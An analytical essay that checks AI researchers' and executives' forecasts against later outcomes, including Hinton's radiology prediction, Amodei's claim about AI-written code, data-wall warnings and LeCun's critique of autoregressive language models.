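Hinton's forecast has held up best on accuracy. The strongest evidence comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where the MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two ways of reading their scans. Two radiologists read each scan in the standard group. In the other group, software first scored each scan for risk, then one radiologist read it, and a second read it only if the score was high. The trial's researchers reported in 2025 that using the software found 29 per cent more cancers with 44 per cent less reading. In 2026 they reported that cancers appearing between screenings, often because screening had missed them, were about 12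 per cent less common with the software, which easily met the trial's test of being no worse.

That result is impressive, but at least one radiologist still looked at every scan. The trial compared radiologists who had software with radiologists who didn't, while Hinton's claim compared software with radiologists. Breast screening is also an unusually favourable case for software, because it involves one main question about a standard type of image.

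By 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than a thousand medical devices that use AI, about three quarters of them for radiology. The *New York Times* reported in May 2025 that radiologists at the Mayo Clinic were using AI for tasks such as sharpening images and measuring kidney volume. The clinic had over 400 radiologists, 55 per cent more than in 2016. American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places in 2025.

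The labour forecast failed. According to The Decoder, Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had focused too narrowly on image analysis and had been wrong about the speed but right about the direction. He added that AI was making radiologists "a whole lot more efficient". His defence is fair for the accuracy claim but not for his advice to stop training radiologists, which depended on the date. American doctors spend about five years training in radiology after medical school. If hospitals had followed his advice in 2016, new radiologists would have stopped arriving in about 2021, when they were still needed. A doctor writing in The New Republic in 2024 knew at least a few people who had chosen other careers because of predictions like his.

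### Why good image reading did not remove the jobs

Hinton argued that hospitals need no new radiologists because software reads images better, but that conclusion doesn't follow without several further assumptions.

Radiologists do a good deal besides reading scans. They advise other doctors on which scan to order, carry out procedures, supervise staff and talk to patients. A study of three Vancouver hospitals, published in 2013, found that radiologists spent about 36 per cent of their time interpreting images. Suppose a share $s$ of the working day goes on reading, and software removes a fraction $f$ of that time. If the rest of the work takes as long as before, each radiologist can handle

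$$\frac{1}{1 - s f}$$

times as many patients. With $s = 0.36$ and software that removes all the reading ($f = 1$), this is 1.56. If the radiologist still has to check the result, so that only half the reading time disappears, it is 1.22. Patient numbers growing by 2 per cent a year would use up that gain in ten years, leaving the number of jobs unchanged. Faster reading can speed up that growth, since doctors order more scans when they get the results sooner.

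Software also tends to cover only part of reading a scan. Most authorised products detect one finding or a handful, such as bleeding in the brain, whereas a chest scan can show hundreds of different problems. A hospital with ten excellent products still needs people to notice problems the products don't cover and to take responsibility when the software is wrong.

In 2016, Ng thought the assistant's job was safe from automation because it consisted of many different tasks. His reasoning was sound, but he didn't apply it to the radiologist, whose job also consists of many different tasks. Reading scans was the part of that job that a deep learning researcher could see from outside the hospital.

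### How Hinton and Bengio changed their minds in 2023

Hinton left Google in the spring of 2023 and said he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people, as Fortune (2023) reported. He now thought they were very close to doing so. In an interview quoted in Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*, he said he had previously believed this was "30 to 50 years or even longer away". That range starts earlier than his 2015 forecast, which ruled it out within 55 years, though he may have shortened his estimate in between.

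His main reason was a comparison between brains and computers, from which he concluded that digital computation was "just better". Two copies of the same network can study different data and then combine the changes to their weights, so that each gains what the other learned. No two brains have the same connections, so people have to pass on knowledge slowly, by talking and writing. Analytics India Magazine quotes him as saying that GPT-4 had thousands of times more knowledge than a person in about 2 per cent as many weights.

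This mechanistic argument is a good reason to expect machines to overtake people eventually, but it doesn't indicate when. Copies of a network could already share their weights in 2015. The difference since then was that the chatbots of 2022 and 2023 had impressed him. He reached a date by projecting the progress of the last five years forwards, without saying how to measure that progress.

His dates since then have been correspondingly vague. In a 2023 interview carried by Technology Times, he expected the crucial time to come in five to 20 years but would not rule out one year or 100. In his 2024 Romanes Lecture at Oxford, he gave a probability of 0.5 for the next 20 years. "Five to 20 years" usually means that something will probably happen in that range, whereas a probability of 0.5 leaves an equal chance that it happens later or never.

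In April 2025 he said four to 19 years, or 2029 to 2044. That range had hardly moved from his 2023 forecast of five to 20 years, or 2028 to 2043, though PPC Land's *AI pioneer warns of superintelligence takeover within next two decades* calls the new estimate a significant acceleration. The newer part of the 2025 interview was his view that there was "a good chance" of ten years or less.

Bengio changed his mind the same year. In written testimony to a United States Senate subcommittee in July 2023, he said that leading researchers, himself included, had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away and now believed it could arrive within a few years or decades. He was especially worried that it could arrive within five years, because people would need longer to prepare. His earlier timeline is known from this later account, so it deserves less weight than Hinton's 2015 remark,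 which a reporter wrote down at the time. His new timeline is so wide that almost nothing in the next ten years could refute it. Bengio was mainly arguing that governments should prepare for the early end of the range, an argument that doesn't require a central estimate.

### Amodei on how much code AI would write

Dario Amodei, who had left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic, made a far more precise forecast on 10 March 2025. According to the Council on Foreign Relations transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he said that AI would be writing 90 per cent of the code "in three to six months", and that in twelve months "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all ...". The first forecast was therefore due by 10 September 2025 at the latest, and the second by March 2026, though many reports of the second omitted the word "may".

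Amodei did not say whose code he meant. His forecast sounds like a claim about all programmers, and on that reading it failed by a wide margin. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), a study in *Science* of more than 30 million changes to software on the website GitHub, estimated that AI wrote 29 per cent of Python functions in the United States. Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code* dates that figure to the end of 2024, so it serves only as a baseline for the forecast. For the period after the deadline, Lenz's *What percentage of code is written by AI in 2026?* cites an analysis of 4.2 million developers that put the share at 26.9 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. The two figures measure different things, so they don't show that the share fell, but neither is near 90 per cent.

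Nobody knows exactly what share of code AI writes, because AI-written code doesn't have to be labelled. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (Nesbitt, 2026) found AI labels on about 4 per cent of 308,354 changes to widely used open-source software. That is a minimum, since many programmers who use AI leave no trace of it.

The most charitable reading limits the claim to Anthropic. Ryan Greenblatt checked it a month after the deadline in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* and estimated that AI was writing about half of the code merged into the company's shared codebase. A minority of teams had reached 90 per cent. Amodei had meanwhile told an interviewer that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and, when asked again, that it was true "on many teams".

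Greenblatt also tried to say how wrong the forecast was. If Amodei's middle estimate was 4.5 months, he was implying a chance of about 65 per cent that it would happen within six, and so 35 per cent that it wouldn't. Suppose a doubter had put the chance of a miss at 75 per cent. A standard way to score them is to take the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities they gave to what happened:

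$$\log_2\frac{0.75}{0.35} \approx 1.1 \text{ bits}$$

Greenblatt thinks he would have beaten Amodei by a little over one bit, though he didn't write down his own probabilities beforehand. One bit is a modest loss, about what a forecaster loses to a rival by giving even odds to something the rival was correctly sure of.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* later reported that in May 2026 its model Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the company's merged code, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure probably understates Claude's share, because other automatic tools wrote some of the remaining code and the company can't trace everything Claude wrote. The company's leaders have estimated 90 per cent or more when they include scripts and experiments. The change took little more than a year. Amodei was right about its direction at his own company, but his forecast was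 at least several months too early.

The claim was also less dramatic than it sounded, because Amodei said in the same answer that programmers would still decide what to build and how the parts should fit together, and that they would be more productive for as long as AI couldn't do those things. At least for the near future, he avoided Hinton's mistake of treating one task as the whole job. He also predicted that day, with 70 or 80 per cent confidence, that models would be as intelligent as Nobel prize winners across many fields within two to four years. This was his boldest forecast of the day, and it is still open.

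### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal "according to our measurements".

OpenAI defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including ones that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its evidence is mostly about how much its staff use agents. By mid-August, the research staff were running 3.1 working days of agent time for every day of human work. That figure measures how much work they handed over, and it includes time agents spent failing. The company also reports that the agents' success rate, as judged by another AI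 system, rose between January and July. But people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, which are shorter than the few-day tasks in the definition.

A human intern also needs help, so these interventions don't refute the claim. But OpenAI chose and defined the goal, collected the data and graded the result, and outsiders can't check the data or the grading. The prediction also differs from Hinton's, because OpenAI could put money, computers and staff into meeting its own deadline, while Hinton had no control over what hospitals would buy. Meeting its own target shows that a company can plan, but it doesn't show that the company can forecast things outside its control.

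### Which forecasts were too slow and which too fast

The table gives the position in early October 2026.

| Speaker and date | Claim | Deadline | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poggio, October 2014 | Describing images needs at least 20 more years of research | Not before 2034 | Far too slow | The New Yorker |
| Ng, March 2015 | Worrying about evil AI is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars | None | Cannot be scored | Conference talk |
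| Hinton, 2015 | AI "no sooner than 2070" | Not before 2070 | Open, but he abandoned it in 2023 | The New Yorker |
| Sutton, 2015 | 25 per cent chance of AI by 2030 | 2030 | Open | The New Yorker |
| Hinton, 2016 | Deep learning will do better than radiologists in five years, or perhaps ten | 2021 or late 2026 | Too fast for the job as a whole, partly right about reading images | Data Skeptic |
| Hinton, 2023 | Machines smarter than people in five to 20 years | 2028 to 2043 | Open | Technology Times |
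| Bengio, July 2023 | Human-level AI possible within a few years or decades | None | Open | Senate testimony |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90 per cent of code in three to six months | September 2025 | Too fast | Council on Foreign Relations |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI "may" write essentially all code in twelve months | March 2026 | Not reached, though "may" protects it | Council on Foreign Relations |
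| Altman, October 2025 | Intern-level research assistant | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own measurements | eWeek |

Researchers mostly predicted too late a date for what programs could do in a demonstration or a test, such as captioning a photograph or writing an essay. They predicted too early a date for programs taking over a large share of the work in a real occupation. Hinton made both kinds of error within about a year, so general optimism or pessimism can't explain them. A better explanation is that the two kinds of forecast concern different things. A single team can produce a new ability, and others learn of it when it is announced. Replacing people at work requires the program to handle unusual cases too, and then thousands of organisations have to change what they do.

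This pattern comes from a handful of cases and doesn't hold for every period. The founders of symbolic AI predicted abilities too early as well. The forecasts here that predicted abilities too late date from 2014 to 2018, before anyone had seen what large language models could do.

Being right about neural networks did not enable researchers to predict when particular abilities would arrive. Hinton was confident in neural networks because of how they learn, but he could not infer from this how much computing power or data each ability would need. In a conversation published as Valence's *AI Unpacked with Geoffrey Hinton*, he said that in 2010 even people who believed in neural networks would not have expected anything like GPT-4 within 14 years. By 2014, Ilya Sutskever had bet on scaling up neural networks, but he gave no dates to check. Amodei predicted timing better than Hinton, perhaps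 because he was extending trends he could observe inside his own company.

In a quotation collected in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI forecasting*, Hinton now compares forecasting to looking into fog, where one can see clearly for a year or two and then not at all. By that standard, his 2015 date and his radiology deadline deserved little confidence. But Amodei forecast only six months ahead and was still wrong, even about his own company.

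## Forecasts that data and pretraining would run out

After 2020, builders improved language models largely by training bigger ones on more text. From 2022, some researchers warned that this could not go on for long because the supply of human-written text is limited. They expected a "data wall", the point at which pretraining stops improving for lack of new human-written text.

The warning follows from the scaling laws. By Hoffmann and colleagues' rule of 2022, data has to grow with the square root of compute, so a hundred times the compute needs ten times the text. The blogger nostalgebraist was arguing within months of their paper that high-quality text would soon be the bottleneck. (Yann LeCun's objection is a different one, that predicting text is the wrong method however much text there is.)

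### How much text there is

In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) tried to predict when training data would run out. They worked mostly at Epoch AI, which does not build large models, so this is an outsider's forecast, but it is still the best one to compare the builders' forecasts against.

"Will We Run Out of Data?", first released in late 2022, forecast that developers would use up high-quality text, such as books, news articles and scientific papers, probably before 2026, and lower-quality text between 2030 and 2050. By the paper's 2024 revision, other researchers had weakened the case for the early date by showing that carefully filtered web pages could produce better models than hand-picked collections, and that training a model on the same text several times could be useful.

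The revised estimate starts with the number of web pages that Google indexes, about 250 billion. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes:

$$\frac{250 \times 10^{9} \times 7{,}000}{4} \approx 4.4 \times 10^{14}$$

That is 440 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues' median is 510 trillion, because they used ranges instead of single values and some of the ranges skew upwards. They estimate that 10 to 40 per cent of this text is good enough to train on, and that repeating it in training is equivalent to having three to five times as much. A fifth of 510 trillion, counted four times, is about 400 trillion tokens, which is their figure for the effective stock.

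The largest training sets of 2024 had 10 to 15 trillion tokens, and the size of training sets had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. Starting from 15 trillion, the time until one training run needs the whole stock is

$$t = \frac{\log(400/15)}{\log 2.4} \approx 3.8 \text{ years}$$

This gives early 2028. Villalobos and colleagues also got a median of 2028, with a range from 2026 to 2032, and they expected the limit about a year sooner if developers kept training models on more text than Hoffmann's rule recommends. Training a model on the whole stock under that rule would take about $5 \times 10^{28}$ operations, roughly a thousand times their figure for GPT-4.

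The size of the web is very uncertain, and their estimate of the raw stock ranges from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion tokens. But as with Moravec's estimate of the brain, fast growth makes the date less sensitive to this uncertainty. At that rate, a stock four times as large lasts only another year and seven months. The date depends more on the growth rate, which they had estimated from about 80 language models.

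They also considered the obvious ways to get more data. Using private messages and closed platforms such as Facebook might delay the limit by a year and a half, but it would seriously harm people's privacy. Images and video would not add enough data to prevent the limit. Ten million people typing for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, but their wages would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

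Villalobos and colleagues wrote that human text could not sustain scaling beyond the decade, but that developers would probably get around the problem by using data more efficiently, drawing on other kinds of data, or having models generate their own. People who cite the paper as a prediction of stagnation leave out these expected workarounds.

### What builders said from 2023 to 2025

Dario Amodei gave the clearest numerical forecast, a 10 per cent chance in 2023 that scaling would stagnate for lack of data, as Villalobos and colleagues note. He set no deadline, so nobody can resolve the forecast. Had it been resolved as "no" in late 2026, his log score would have been $\log_2(0.9/0.5)$, or about 0.85 bits, better than that of a forecaster who gave even odds.

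Ilya Sutskever, who had been among the first to bet on scale, changed his view more visibly. In April 2023, in Stanford eCorner's clip *The Future of Deep Learning* (2023), he said that a lot of progress had come from scaling, most of all between GPT-1 and GPT-3, and that things would now "change a little bit" because large training runs now needed more time and infrastructure. He still expected robust progress from improvements in many areas.

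The question became public in November 2024, when The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Both reports relied on unnamed employees. Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to found Safe Superintelligence, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued.

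Sam Altman answered on 14 November by posting "there is no wall", without saying which wall he meant. OpenAI had previewed a new kind of model, o1, two months earlier and would announce its successor, o3, five weeks later, so he probably had good reason to expect progress that didn't depend on more text. He was also raising money for OpenAI, whose value depended on continued progress. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, was more cautious, saying in December that progress would be harder in 2025 because the easy gains had already been made.

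Later that month Sutskever spoke at the NeurIPS machine learning conference, which was honouring the translation paper he had presented there in 2014. "Pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end," he said, as Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist* reported. He said compute was growing but data was not, because "we have but one internet". He called data the fossil fuel of AI. He added that "we've hit peak data and there'll be no more", according to the transcript in CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training*.

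Taken literally, that last claim was wrong. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that people uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens of text to the internet in 2024 alone, though much of it went into messages and closed platforms. The largest known training sets were about 4% of the effective stock. A more sensible reading is that the supply of text could no longer keep up with compute. The Decoder suggested that Sutskever meant the knowledge a model can extract from text, which copying files doesn't increase. Under either reading, pretraining could still bring several more years of improvement, and according to *OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever says the way AI is built is about to change*, a news report on the talk, he thought existing data could take AI further.

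He gave no date for his forecast that pretraining as people knew it would end. His suggestions for what would come next were more useful, and included agents and synthetic data, meaning training data that models produce.

In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that 2012 to 2020 had been an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and that the field was now returning to research, "just with big computers". He doubted that a hundred times more scale would transform everything. Many listeners took this as a forecast of stagnation. A few days later he posted a correction, saying that scaling current methods would keep bringing improvements but that something important would still be missing.

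The correction makes his position consistent but also very hard to refute, because he can say he expected both the models' improvements and any way in which they still fall short of people. His company had far less computing power than OpenAI or Google, so it stood to benefit if ideas came to matter more than scale. That doesn't show he was wrong, but it is a reason to look for evidence beyond his authority.

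### Why progress did not stall

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the most convenient way to check whether progress stalled. Epoch AI built it from nearly 40 standard tests, called benchmarks. The index estimates a score for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. The scale is arbitrary because, as the website Globaia explains, Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful.

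| Model | Released | ECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 |

Between o1 and GPT-6 Astra, the best score rose by about 24 points in less than 21 months, or 14 points a year. That yearly gain is larger than the total gain over the two years from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5.

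Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the scores of record-setting models from September 2024 to June 2026. The line gives 165.3 when extended to Astra's release, and Astra scored slightly above that. Claude Fable 5.2 scored about six points above the line, at the very top of the range in which Epoch expected 90% of new records to fall.

Small differences between these scores don't mean much, because Epoch recalculates the whole index as it adds models and tests. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 166. In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) give it 169 after a change of statistical method. They also warn that Fable 5.2's score is only one data point, though GPT-6.2 Astra matched it within days, according to Zvi's weekly AI newsletter (*AI #195*).

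The claim that progress would stall has therefore failed, at least for the two years after the reports of November 2024. Pichai's milder forecast is harder to judge. The best score rose by 16.5 points in 2024 and 12.4 in 2025, so progress was slower in 2025, as he forecast. But six points of the 2024 gain came from o1, which was released on 17 December. If OpenAI had released it three weeks later, progress would have been much faster in 2025 than in 2024.

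Reasoning models, of which o1 was the first widely known, account for much of what happened. Such a model writes out many intermediate steps before it answers. In training, a program checks the final answer, and reinforcement learning makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. This requires problems with checkable answers but no new human text, and the model can attempt the same problem thousands of times. o1 also did better the longer it worked on a question, so extra compute during use could improve its answers without further training.

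Two pairs of models show how much performance can improve after pretraining. The Chinese company DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, then used reinforcement learning to turn the same pretrained model into R1, released in January 2025. V3 scored 133.1 on the index and R1 scored 139.7. In July 2025 Alibaba released two versions of a single Qwen3 model. The version that reasons at length scored 144.8, and the one that answers directly scored 139.0. Since the models in each pair share their pretraining, the difference of about six points has to come from later training and the extra compute used in answering.

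Epoch estimates that record-setting models that did not reason in this way had been improving by six points a year, so the change of method added roughly a year's progress at once. DeepSeek later reported that R1's reinforcement learning had cost only about $294,000, compared with about $5.6 million for training V3. If the older rate had continued after February 2025, the best score in September 2026 would have been about 145, which o3 had already passed in April 2025.

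The timing doesn't fit perfectly. A separate Epoch AI analysis found that the pace rose from about 8 points a year to about 15 in April 2024, five months before anyone outside OpenAI could use o1. Either something else contributed or the data can't date the change that precisely. The index may also overstate the progress of reasoning models, because benchmarks use problems with checkable answers, and builders can train models on such problems with reinforcement learning.

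Synthetic data helped for a similar reason. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models produced about 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or 36 trillion a year. Most of that is useless for training, and models trained repeatedly on their own output can become more uniform and less realistic. The danger is much smaller where a program can check the work and throw away the mistakes. In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues pointed to successes in mathematics, programming and games, but said it was less clear whether the approach would extend to ordinary language. They and Sutskever had warned of a data shortage, but had also named synthetic data, one of the main ways round it.

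### GPT-4.5 and the return on pretraining

A narrower claim was that pretraining alone would bring smaller gains than before. OpenAI tested this fairly directly on 27 February 2025, when it released Orion as GPT-4.5, its largest model yet, which did not reason at length before answering. Altman warned that it "won't crush benchmarks". OpenAI charged developers 30 times as much for input text as it did with GPT-4o, and ended their access to the model within months.

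GPT-4.5 was a disappointment compared with the other models available. It scored five points below o1, which was two months older, and four points below Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released three days earlier and could sell for far less. Anyone who expected pretraining to keep OpenAI in the lead was wrong.

Compared with earlier models without long reasoning, however, GPT-4.5 did well. Epoch's trend line for such models was at 135.6 on that date, and GPT-4.5 scored 137.6. That was 11 points above the original GPT-4, which was 13 points above the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Andrej Karpathy's rule of thumb was that each half-step in OpenAI's version numbers took about ten times the pretraining compute. If so, the latest tenfold increase brought nearly as large an improvement as the one before. Some of the 11 points came from two years of better methods, so this comparison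 overstates the gain from pretraining, but progress does not appear to have plateaued.

The disagreement may be partly about what "less" means. Under a scaling law, each further improvement of similar size costs about ten times as much as the one before. A company can find the same improvement acceptable at $10 million and absurd at $1 billion, particularly after discovering that reinforcement learning gives half as much for under $1 million. If "less" means less per dollar, the claim was right in early 2025. Pretraining's return per dollar had fallen well behind that of reinforcement learning, even though its gains had not obviously dropped below what the scaling law predicted.

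Oriol Vinyals, one of the leaders of Google's Gemini project, disputed even this when the company released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. He credited better pretraining as well as better later training, and wrote that the improvement over Gemini 2.5 was as big as any the team had seen, with "no walls in sight". Vinyals and Sutskever, who had written the 2014 translation paper with one other researcher, now disagreed in public about whether pretraining could still improve models much.

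Gemini 3 Pro scored seven points higher than the June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large gain for five months. But Google changed both stages of training and did not publish how much each contributed. Vinyals knew far more about the training than any outsider, but he was describing his own team's product in the week of its release.

Some evidence from 2026 points the same way. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that in November OpenAI published figures on how the perplexity of its pretrained models had improved over time. A loss of $L$ nats is a perplexity of $e^{L}$, so the loss of 1.73 that the scaling law gave for GPT-3 is a perplexity of about 5.6, as though the model were choosing among 5.6 equally likely tokens. OpenAI proposed the measure as a way for companies to help pace the development of AI, which would make little sense if pretraining had stopped improving.

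Anthropic was also still planning to pretrain new models. Linford (2026), in *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge*, reports that the company delayed pretraining for its next frontier model until January 2027. It did so to slow down, which would have been unnecessary if it expected pretraining to achieve nothing.

Falling perplexity doesn't show how much pretraining adds to a finished model. To separate the two stages, an outsider would need to know at least how much compute went into each. Epoch AI has a method for dividing past progress between more training compute and better software, but the method requires compute figures, and nobody has published estimates for the closed frontier models of 2026. The share of the 24 points from o1 to Astra that came from pretraining is therefore unknown. It could be small, or more than half if a better pretrained model also learns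 more from reinforcement learning.

The claim about pretraining held for the choice companies faced in early 2025, between a much larger model and a model that reasons. Whether it holds for later models is still unsettled.

### Whether the text ran out on schedule

In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues forecast that developers would exhaust high-quality text before 2026. Developers may well have used most of the books and articles they could get by then, but the expected shortage did not stop them, because well-filtered web pages turned out to be good enough. The forecast had defined useful text too narrowly, and Villalobos and colleagues corrected this in 2024, a year and a half before the deadline.

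The revised forecast, for 2028 with a range from 2026 to 2032, is still open, but it passed an early check. If training sets grew 2.4-fold a year from the 15 trillion tokens that Meta used for Llama 3 in April 2024, they would reach 36 trillion in April 2025. Alibaba released its first Qwen3 models that month and said it had trained them on about 36 trillion tokens. The match is partly luck, and Alibaba's total included synthetic text, which doesn't draw on the stock of human writing.

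Builders may not keep to that rate. Bogaart and colleagues report that new AI computing capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with about sixfold in 2023. If the largest pretraining runs grew only that fast, their data would grow by a factor of $\sqrt{2.5}$, or about 1.6, each year under Hoffmann's rule. Again starting from 15 trillion tokens in 2024, the data would reach 400 trillion tokens in about 2031.

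In a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, Epoch AI extrapolated compute, power and data to 2030 and judged that builders could probably overcome the bottlenecks in each. The report agrees with what Villalobos and colleagues had concluded about text, but both came from Epoch AI, so it is weak independent confirmation.

The 2028 date will be hard to score even after it passes, because the leading closed developers don't publish the size of their training sets or how much of the text people wrote. The forecast also assumed that the trends of 2024 would continue, and reinforcement learning has since given builders another use for their compute. If they put most of their additional compute into it, human text could last well past 2032 even if Villalobos and colleagues measured the stock correctly.

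## The claim that next-word prediction is a dead end

Yann LeCun thinks a system trained to predict words cannot reach human-level intelligence, no matter how much text it learns from, because text leaves out most of what people know. His explanations are detailed enough that others can check parts of them.

In a March 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*), Yann LeCun said that a machine could probably learn how the world works by predicting what happens next, but "most probably" not by predicting words. He said intelligence requires four abilities: understanding the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning and planning. In his view, language models had none of these or only very primitive versions.

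### What text leaves out

LeCun supports this view with a comparison of data. In 2024 he put the training text of a large model at $10^{13}$ tokens of two bytes each, which a person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to get through. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and he estimated that the optic nerves carry 20 million bytes a second:

$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2 \times 10^{7} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{15} \text{ bytes}$$

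The child has therefore received more than fifty times as much data as the model. But in January 2025, at the Davos session transcribed in the World Economic Forum's *Debating Technology*, he put the optic nerves at two million bytes a second and the training text at 20 to 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each. On those figures, the child and the model have received roughly equal amounts. His conclusion stayed the same even though the ratio had changed about fiftyfold in ten months, so it must rest on something other than the ratio. Bytes are also a poor measure of learning, since a child who stares at a wall for a minute receives over a hundred million of them.

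LeCun's better argument is that people don't write down what everybody already knows, much as Dreyfus had argued that nobody can list the facts behind everyday judgements. Fridman objected that this knowledge gets into text indirectly. When somebody knocks over a mug, he said, a friend jokes about it, and one could learn from a trillion such jokes that mugs fall and break. LeCun replied that most of what babies learn about the world is not in text.

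In a January 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Dark Matter of Intelligence and Self-Supervised Learning*, Yann LeCun had already given an example that tests this disagreement. If someone puts an object on a table and pushes the table, anyone can see that the object will move too. He believed that no text explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it from text. He also said that teenagers can learn to drive in about 20 hours because they already know how objects behave.

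GPT-4 was answering LeCun's question correctly in 2023. Text contains many descriptions of trays, trains and spilled drinks, and a model can infer from them that an object usually moves with the surface it rests on, even if no sentence states this rule. Correct answers from later models are weaker evidence, because LeCun's example and its answer were on the web by then.

LeCun was wrong to say that the information was missing from text. One can still defend him by distinguishing an answer in words from a physical skill. An object stays in place on a moving table only while friction can keep up with the table's acceleration, which for a friction coefficient of 0.3 means less than about 3 metres per second squared. Someone carrying a loaded table judges this by feel, and a model that writes "the object moves with the table" may not be able to.

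### What LeCun would build instead

LeCun's position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposed an alternative system. The system's main part is a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next, including what would happen if the system took a certain action.

The obvious way to train a network on video is to show it part of a clip and have it predict the rest. A text model can give a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but nobody knows how to do the same for every possible frame of video. If a camera pans across a room, a network may be able to predict a wall, but not the details of the painting on it or the texture of the carpet. LeCun's group at Meta spent about ten years trying to learn from video by predicting pixels, and he called the results a failure.

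His solution is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network, an encoder, turns a complete video into a list of numbers that describes it. A nearly identical encoder does the same for a copy with parts hidden. A third network then predicts the first description from the second. Because the system doesn't have to reproduce the pixels, the description can record that leaves are moving on a tree without recording where each leaf is. Researchers need extra methods to keep the encoders from giving every video the same description, which would make the predictions perfect but useless.

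With a world model $f$, a system could plan. If $s_t$ is its description of the situation at time $t$ and $a_t$ is an action, it predicts

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$$

and can repeat this for a whole series of actions. It then searches for the series whose predicted end is closest to the goal. Engineers have planned rocket trajectories in this way since the 1960s, though they wrote the model themselves.

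LeCun said in 2024 that nobody knew how to train a machine to learn to plan at several levels of detail, as people do. Someone going from his New York office to Paris plans to get to the airport, which requires finding a taxi, which requires standing up, but doesn't plan every muscle movement in advance. LeCun considered this ability necessary, so the design he was comparing with existing language models was still incomplete.

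For questions in words, LeCun wants a model that scores whole answers, giving good ones a low score (or "energy"). The system would search for a low-scoring answer before writing anything. Searching over actual wording would be infeasible, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{500}$ possible answers of 100 tokens. *Why Energy-Based Models?* (2026), an article on a Stanford website, makes a similar point, that token-by-token prediction spreads out work that the alternatives still have to do somewhere. LeCun would search among abstract descriptions of answers instead of their wording, then have a simple autoregressive decoder put the chosen one into words, one token at a time.

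### The compounding-error argument

LeCun also has a mathematical objection to systems that decide as they write. Because an autoregressive model predicts each token from the ones before it, it has to build on its own mistakes. Suppose each token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. If these errors are independent and permanent, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability

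$$P = (1-e)^n$$

For $e = 0.01$, this is 37 per cent at 100 tokens and about 0.004 per cent at 1,000. LeCun's slides, quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, give the formula with the condition "assuming independence of errors". He told Fridman that independence was "a very strong assumption".

The algebra in the error-compounding argument is correct. Miranda (2026) accepts it in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* but asks whether real systems meet the argument's conditions, especially systems that use a program to check their work.

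To begin with, $e$ is not fixed. The length at which an answer has an even chance of being correct is

$$n_{50} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln(1-e)}$$

which is about 69 tokens for $e = 0.01$ and 693 for $e = 0.001$. Cutting the error rate tenfold therefore makes the answer ten times as long for the same reliability. In posts that a Japanese web page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, reproduces, LeCun accepted that training can reduce $e$ but wrote that it cannot eliminate the problem. That is true of endless answers, but users want answers of a definite length. An even chance of getting 20,000 tokens right needs an error rate of about one in 29,000, which is demanding but not impossible.

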